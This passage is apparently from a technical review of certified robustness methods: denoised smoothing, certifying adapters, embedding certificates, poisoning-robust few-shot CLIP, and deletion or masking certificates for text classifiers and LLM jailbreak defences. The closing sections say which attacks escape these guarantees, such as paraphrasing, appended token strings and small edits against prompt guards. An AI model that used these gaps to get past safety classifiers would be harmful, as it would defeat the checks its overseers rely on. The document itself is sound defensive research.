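Much of the improvement over earlier methods probably comes from the stronger classifier. Deng and colleagues list a large vision transformer trained directly on noisy images, which reached 70.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and did better than the denoiser at radii 2 and 3. The denoiser's main advantage is therefore that the classifier doesn't need retraining. The denoiser also needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it could work with a model available only through an online service.

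### Adapting the classifier to the denoiser

The denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps. In tests by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised a WideResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, added an attack to this fine-tuning. The attack, usually a single gradient step, changes the noise to make the denoised image as hard as possible to classify. They train only the classifier and keep the diffusion model frozen. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% with no fine-tuning, 68% with fine-tuning on ordinary noise and 74% with fine-tuning on the attack's noise. At radius 3, the figures were 13%, 22%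 and 29%.

These figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of three to five points, but the method was ahead at every radius. On CIFAR-10, however, SmoothAdv did better at small radii.

### Certifying adapters

Deng and colleagues leave out the denoiser and adapt the classifier to noise with a small trainable part. If z(x) is the output of the frozen feature extractor and a(x) that of the adapter, a new final layer classifies

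$$z(x+\delta) + a(x+\delta)$$

and training adjusts only the adapter and the final layer. For a vision transformer, the adapter is a rank-4 version of LoRA, which adds about 0.3 million weights to a model of 304 million. This needs access to the model's internals, unlike denoised smoothing, but each noisy copy goes through only one large network instead of two.

On ImageNet, the larger adapted model reached 75.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 65.1% at radius 1. A developer still needs one adapter per noise level or a combination of several. Combining three adapters lowered accuracy by two to four points at each noise level compared with the matching adapter alone. Training one adapter on all three levels was much worse.

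Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are hard to believe without a replication. They report 96.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 67.1% for the next best method in their comparison. One possible explanation is that they enlarged the small images before adding noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels would then remove most of the noise, and the radius would no longer be comparable with those in other papers.

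### Certification with little data

Training a denoiser or an adapter usually requires the original training images, which the model's owner may not share. Nayak and colleagues tried to train a denoiser on 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. A standard denoiser overfitted badly, and even with weight decay and mild image augmentation, the system certified only 9.2% of test images at radius 0.25.

The method makes the small dataset more varied by adding two new versions of each image. An attack creates the first, which lies just across the classifier's boundary. The second has classifier scores between those of the original and the boundary version. The denoiser learns to clean noisy copies of all three so that the frozen classifier responds to them as it does to the original. Further terms in the loss match the overall distribution of features. The method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25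 to 27.2% and accuracy on unattacked images from 29.8% to 57.6%. Most of the gain came from the in-between images, since the boundary images alone didn't help at that radius.

If the owner allows only queries, a developer can train a substitute model on the answers and use its gradients to train the denoiser. This lowered performance only slightly. But 27.2% is about half of what denoised smoothing achieved with all the data, so a public diffusion model is probably a better choice when one exists for similar images. The small-data method would be more useful for specialised images, such as medical scans.

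### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives the share of ImageNet images certified at each ℓ2 radius. DiffSmooth (2023) denoises each copy and then adds a second round of noise, so it needs several times as many passes. DMAE (2023) pretrains an encoder to reconstruct partly hidden, noisy images. Deng and colleagues collected the figures for both.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
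| Noise training, 2019 | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Noise training, large vision transformer | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no training | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| DMAE, large version | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Certifying adapter, large version | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| Diffusion denoiser with attacked noise, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
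| LipNeXt, 2026 | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The 2024 and 2025 methods are not clearly better than those from 2023, particularly because the tests used only 100 to 1,000 images. LipNeXt is far behind at radius 1, but its certificates have no chance of error and need only one forward pass. All of these certified figures are well below the robustness measured by attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, AdvXL withstood AutoAttack on 70.4% of images, while the best certified figure in the table is 41.5%.

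### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they require of the developer:

| Method | Training | Computation per certificate | Norm in the usual tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-based training | A new network, usually with PGD attacks as well | A verifier, which may take many minutes | ℓ∞ | Full control of training |
| Lipschitz-limited network | A new network with a special design | One pass | ℓ2 | Full control of training |
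| Noise training | One model per noise level | 10,000–100,000 passes | ℓ2 | All weights |
| SmoothAdv | As above, multiplied by attack steps and noisy copies | 10,000–100,000 passes | ℓ2 | All weights |
| Denoiser and frozen classifier | None if a suitable diffusion model exists | 10,000–100,000 passes through both networks | ℓ2 | Predicted labels |
| Certifying adapter | A small adapter per noise level | 10,000–100,000 passes | ℓ2 | Internal features and gradients |

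For a large pretrained classifier, a denoiser is the easiest place to start because it needs no training and no access to the weights. However, it adds computation for each image, which may be acceptable for a few important decisions but not for a service that answers millions of queries. An adapter makes more sense if the developer controls the model and expects to certify many images, since it avoids running a diffusion model on every noisy copy.

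## Certified robustness for embeddings and generated text

Encoders and free-form text have no top class whose lead a certificate could protect, so the developer has to choose something else to guarantee. There are four main candidates:

- The distance an embedding can move. Any system built on the encoder can use this guarantee, but its developer still has to find out how much movement the system can tolerate.
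- A later result, such as the class or caption nearest to the embedding. This is easier to interpret but covers only one task.
- A safe-or-unsafe verdict on a language model's answer. This turns free text back into two classes, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge that gives the verdict.
- The text itself. This is usually too strict, because a different wording can be just as good an answer.

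### How averaging limits an embedding's movement

FARE trains an encoder to keep its embeddings still under attack but doesn't prove a limit on how far they can move. Averaging over noise provides one. For an encoder f, the equivalent of counting a classifier's votes on noisy copies is to average the embeddings of those copies:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

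Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved that if every embedding has length 1, then

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

Directly extending the proof for classification to embeddings gives a bound that loosens as the embedding dimension grows. Pautov and colleagues adjusted the proof so that the bound is the same as for a single score. With σ = 0.5, the averaged embedding moves by at most 1.60 per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, so an input change of 0.25 moves it by at most 0.40.

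Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, derived a slightly tighter limit for a change of length d:

$$2\left(\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{-d}{2\sigma}\Big)\right)$$

For the same example, with σ = 0.5 and d = 0.25, this gives 0.395. The noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image form two distributions that overlap by about 80%, and the overlapping part contributes the same embeddings to both averages. In the worst case, the other 20% switches from one embedding to its exact opposite, a distance of 2, which moves the average by about 0.4.

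The tighter limit matters more for large changes. At d = 2, it limits the movement to 1.9, while the simple formula gives 3.2, even though two averaged embeddings can never be more than 2 apart.

A change of 0.25 is very small for a full-size image, far less than moving every pixel value by one brightness level.

### From distance to a retrieval result

An image search returns the stored picture whose embedding is nearest to that of the query. Wu and colleagues count a search as correct if the result has the same label as the query. Suppose the nearest picture with the right label is 0.5 away and the nearest with a wrong label is 0.9 away. The margin m is then 0.4. If the query's embedding moves by less than half the margin, the nearest picture still has the right label. Combining this with the tighter limit gives a certified radius of

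$$R = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac m8\Big)$$

which is 0.13 for this query with σ = 0.5. The margin can't exceed 2, so the radius can't exceed 1.35σ, however good the encoder is. For a classifier's votes, the cap with 100,000 samples is 3.8σ.

The program also has to estimate the average from samples, which introduces error. Wu and colleagues prove that this error depends only weakly on the number of dimensions. By their formula, an estimate from 10,000 noisy copies of a 512-number embedding falls within 0.06 of the true average, with a 0.1% chance of failure. That is still about 30% of the 0.2 that the query in the example can tolerate.

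Pautov and colleagues certify few-shot classification, in which a system learns new classes from a few labelled examples each. The system averages the embeddings in each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average. The paper's formula for the distance to the boundary between two classes seems to contain a mistake, because it divides by the squared distance between the two averages instead of the distance. If a picture's embedding is 0.6 from one average and 0.9 from the other, and the averages are 0.8 apart, the boundary is 0.28 away, but the published formula gives 0.35. A certificate based on that figure would overstate the system's robustness.

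### Feature-Space Smoothing

These general limits assume the worst about the encoder. A certificate can be stronger if it takes account of how steady the encoder is on a particular image. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, measure the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of noisy copies and the embedding of the clean image, then rescale it to a score between 0 and 1:

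$$S = \tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb{E}\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))\big)$$

For any altered image x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε, the guarantee is

$$\cos\big(g(x'),f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

This is essentially the smoothing theorem for classes, with S in place of the top class's probability. If the average similarity is 0.8, then S = 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and a change of 0.25, the similarity can't fall below 0.57.

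Ordinary encoders' embeddings change too much under noise for this to give useful certificates. Xia and colleagues therefore add two small networks and leave the encoder frozen. A denoiser with about 10 million weights cleans each noisy copy before it enters the encoder, and a second network corrects the resulting embedding. Both learn without labels, mainly by bringing the embeddings of noisy images closer to those of clean ones.

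The team tested CLIP and two similar encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They trained the added networks on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows the share of images whose similarity was certified to stay above 0.5, with σ = 0.5:

| Encoder | Radius 0.25, encoder alone | Radius 0.25, with added networks | Radius 0.5, with added networks | Radius 0.75, with added networks |
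|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.6% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 5.6% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.1% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

The added networks make a very large difference, but the radii come directly from the estimated score, without the usual allowance for sampling error. These figures are therefore estimates rather than strict guarantees, though the correction would probably be modest with 10,000 samples.

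### Classes and captions

A similarity of 0.5 means nothing to a user until it is tied to a result. For a choice between captions, let a₁ and a₂ be the clean picture's similarities to the best caption and a competitor, and let ρ be the similarity between the two captions. The order of the two can't change as long as the altered embedding keeps a similarity to the clean one above

$$\gamma = \sqrt{1-\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

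An image's CLIP similarities to different captions are often close together. Suppose they are 0.30 and 0.20 for two captions whose similarity to each other, ρ, is 0.5. To guarantee that the first caption still scores higher after an attack, the image's embedding must keep a cosine similarity above 0.995 to the original embedding, so a certified similarity of 0.57 would not be enough.

Xia and colleagues certified classification into the 50 ImageNet classes with σ = 0.5, after training a single extra layer for each encoder. They also certified caption retrieval on COCO with σ = 0.25 and no extra training:

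| Encoder | Classes, clean | Classes, radius 0.5 | Classes, radius 1 | Captions, clean | Captions, radius 0.125 | Captions, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.9% | 72.6% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 97.7% | 81.3% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 96.6% | 71.3% | 57.3% | – | – | – |

Ordinary randomized smoothing with the same added networks does about as well on classification, certifying 53.0% at radius 1 with CLIP. This classification task is also much easier than classifying images across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the certifying adapter from Deng and colleagues reached 65.1% at radius 1. Retrieval results are far weaker because many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so other captions score nearly as high as the best one.

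Xia and colleagues explain that classification is easier to certify than the embedding because an embedding can move a long way without crossing a class boundary, but this can be only part of the reason. Even with the most favourable boundary, their formula gives a certified radius of at most σΦ⁻¹(S), so a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5 needs an average similarity of at least 0.95 under noise. The results for CLIP's embeddings imply that fewer than one image in ten reached that similarity, yet half had their classification certified at radius 1. The team probably applied the guarantee to the output of the extra layer, which varies less than the embedding. If so, a developer would need to compute a new certificate for each task rather than certify the encoder once.

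The same method helps in practice against attacks far outside its guarantee. With LLaVA and σ = 0.25, averaging eight noisy copies raised the share of correct captions under a strong published attack from 1% to 65%. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of about 24 on a 224×224 image, while the certified radii are mostly below 1. Using eight noisy copies instead of one increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

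This experiment also shows that a stable embedding doesn't guarantee good text. Under the same attack, TeCoA's embeddings kept an average similarity of 0.67 to their clean versions, compared with 0.59 for the smoothed encoder. Yet only 21% of the captions LLaVA generated from them were correct. Xia and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which had shifted TeCoA's embeddings away from those LLaVA was trained on.

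### Tampering with the labelled examples

If a developer collects the labelled examples for few-shot adaptation from the web, an attacker could tamper with those examples instead of the test pictures. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies CLIP-based classifiers against an attacker who can replace a limited number of examples with anything. The guarantee doesn't cover altered test pictures.

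Their method, LeFCert, measures the distance from the test picture to each of a class's ten examples, drops the four smallest and four largest distances, and adds up the other two. Suppose the sorted distances are

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, **0.30, 0.35**, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.90

The class's score is 0.65, and the class with the lowest score is predicted. An attacker who changes three examples can shift the two middle values by at most three places, so the score stays between 0.35 and 0.95. LeFCert adds a similar term based on the class's caption. It then checks every way the attacker could divide the changes between classes.

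On five classes from Tiered-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, LeFCert had 98% clean accuracy. It certified 92% of test pictures when an attacker could replace any three of the 50 examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method that ignored the captions. Certified accuracy was zero with five replacements, because the attacker could then control half the examples in one class. These results come from only 50 test pictures, but a larger test gave similar figures.

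A variant called LeFCert-LD also limits each altered example to an ℓ2 change of 0.1. Under the bound from Pautov and colleagues, each averaged embedding can then move by at most 0.08 when σ = 1. The variant uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies. It certified 48% of pictures with seven altered examples, but took about an hour for ten small classification tasks, compared with five and a half seconds for the basic method.

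### Deleting words

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense. Defenses usually delete or mask words at random instead. They create many altered copies of a text this way, classify each one and take a vote.

Deletion works because it often removes the attacker's changes. Suppose an attacker replaces r words and the program deletes each word with probability q. With probability qʳ, all the replaced words disappear, and what remains is the same as if nobody had touched the text. So if the winning class has a share p of the votes on the original, its share on the altered text is at least about

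$$p - (1-q^{\,r})$$

With p = 0.97, q = 0.9 and three replaced words, the share stays above 0.69, so the class keeps its majority. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six replacements. The same approach covers inserted and deleted words, so it can certify robustness in edit distance (Levenshtein distance counted in words). Masking puts a blank marker in place of each removed word, which preserves the positions of the others, so standard masking certificates cover only replacements.

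*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognisable. With its spam settings, the program deletes 90% of a 230-word email and 95% of a 460-word one, leaving about 23 words of each. The higher rate raises the cap on certified word replacements from six to 13. A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best rate for each range of lengths.

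They tested both on RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify texts with most of the words missing. Each certificate took 5,000 model calls and had a 5% chance of error, compared with the usual 0.1% for images. The certified edits in the table are averages over all test texts, with wrong answers counted as zero:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, AdaptDel | Certified edits, fixed 90% deletion | Certified edits, AdaptDel | Certified edits, AdaptDel+ |
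|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam detection | 98.0% | 97.7% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news detection | 99.2% | 97.9% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

(One of the paper's tables attaches the film-review and spam results to the wrong datasets. The labels here follow its other results.)

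The method suits spam much better than reviews. A tenth of a spam email probably still looks like spam, but a tenth of a review may not be enough to tell whether the writer gave three stars or four. At least half of the Yelp reviews had no certificate for even one edit.

Huang and colleagues also report that the typical number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only four or five more edits, because with 230 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

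### Masking words in a prompt

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a masking method to ChatGPT-3.5, using only its answers. A language model picks out the most important words in the input. The method then makes 1,000 copies of the input with some of these words replaced by synonyms, keeps the largest group of copies with similar meanings, and takes a vote on ChatGPT-3.5's answers to them.

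The average certified radius, measured in replaced words, was 1.58 for SST-2 (short film-review sentences), 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for GSM8K (school maths problems). A plain masking method reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same tasks.

Although the model can write free text, these tasks are mostly classification. The model is prompted to answer with "positive" or "negative", one of four news topics, or only the final number. GSM8K has no fixed list of answers, but a program can still count identical numbers as votes. The certificate doesn't cover the reasoning that leads to the number.

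There are also several reasons to doubt that these radii are guarantees:

- The proof requires two texts to become identical once the changed words are masked. As described, the method replaces each masked word with a synonym of the original. If an attacker changes that word, its synonyms can change too.
- The formula contains a worst-case factor for how often a change alters the model's answer. Wang, Jin and colleagues estimate this factor by assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy contains the changed words. An attacker would choose words for which this is false.
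- The radius applies to the shortened input. A change elsewhere in the text could affect which words the first step keeps.

CluCERT reduced the success rates of two automated text attacks in tests with Vicuna, an open chat model. On AG News, for example, one attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 47.1% of the time against plain masking. These results are decent evidence that CluCERT is a useful defence, but they are not a proof.

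### What a proof could cover in free text

Guaranteeing the exact text of an answer would mean certifying every token, since changing one token can change the rest of the answer. If each token had a 99% chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, only 13% of 200-token answers could be certified in full. The guarantee would also cover details of wording that don't need protection.

Certifying a safe-or-unsafe verdict is more practical. Xia and colleagues describe earlier work by Seferis and others that classifies a model's outputs as harmful or harmless, which makes smoothing possible again. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a smoothing defence that has a theoretical guarantee and also works on closed models. But a proof about the verdict doesn't ensure that it is correct, since the judge can mistake harmful outputs for harmless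 ones and vice versa.

The larger problem is which changes the certificates cover. "Tell me how to pick a lock" and "Explain the way to open a door without its key" are nearly the same request, but they are eight edits apart, which is more than deletion at a 90% rate can certify. Deletion at that rate also works badly on short requests, because it would remove all seven words of the first sentence about 48% of the time. Most of these certificates also don't cover an attack that adds a string of 20 tokens.

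Edit distance can also be too broad, because a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a certificate covers the removal of "not" from "I would not recommend this film", the model is guaranteed to give the same answer for both versions, so it gets one of them wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

A guarantee that covers changes to only a few words is of little use for a chatbot that has to resist any harmful request. These certificates mostly don't cover paraphrasing, which is one of the easiest attacks to carry out.

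A guarantee can be useful without covering the whole chatbot. Many systems contain components with a narrow job and a fixed set of outputs, such as a spam filter, a guard that blocks prompts or a search for known images, and small edits are a realistic way to attack them. A certificate that covers up to twelve edits won't stop a spammer who rewrites the whole message, but it does rule out the easier trick of scattering a few odd words through an existing one.

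The computation is also more manageable for a small component. Running PromptGuard, which has 86 million weights, on 5,000 copies of a text, each with 90% of the words deleted, would take about as much computation as running an 8-billion-weight model on the full text five times. The developer would first have to retrain the guard to recognise harmful text from a tenth of its words, which is more realistic for long emails and documents than for one-line requests.
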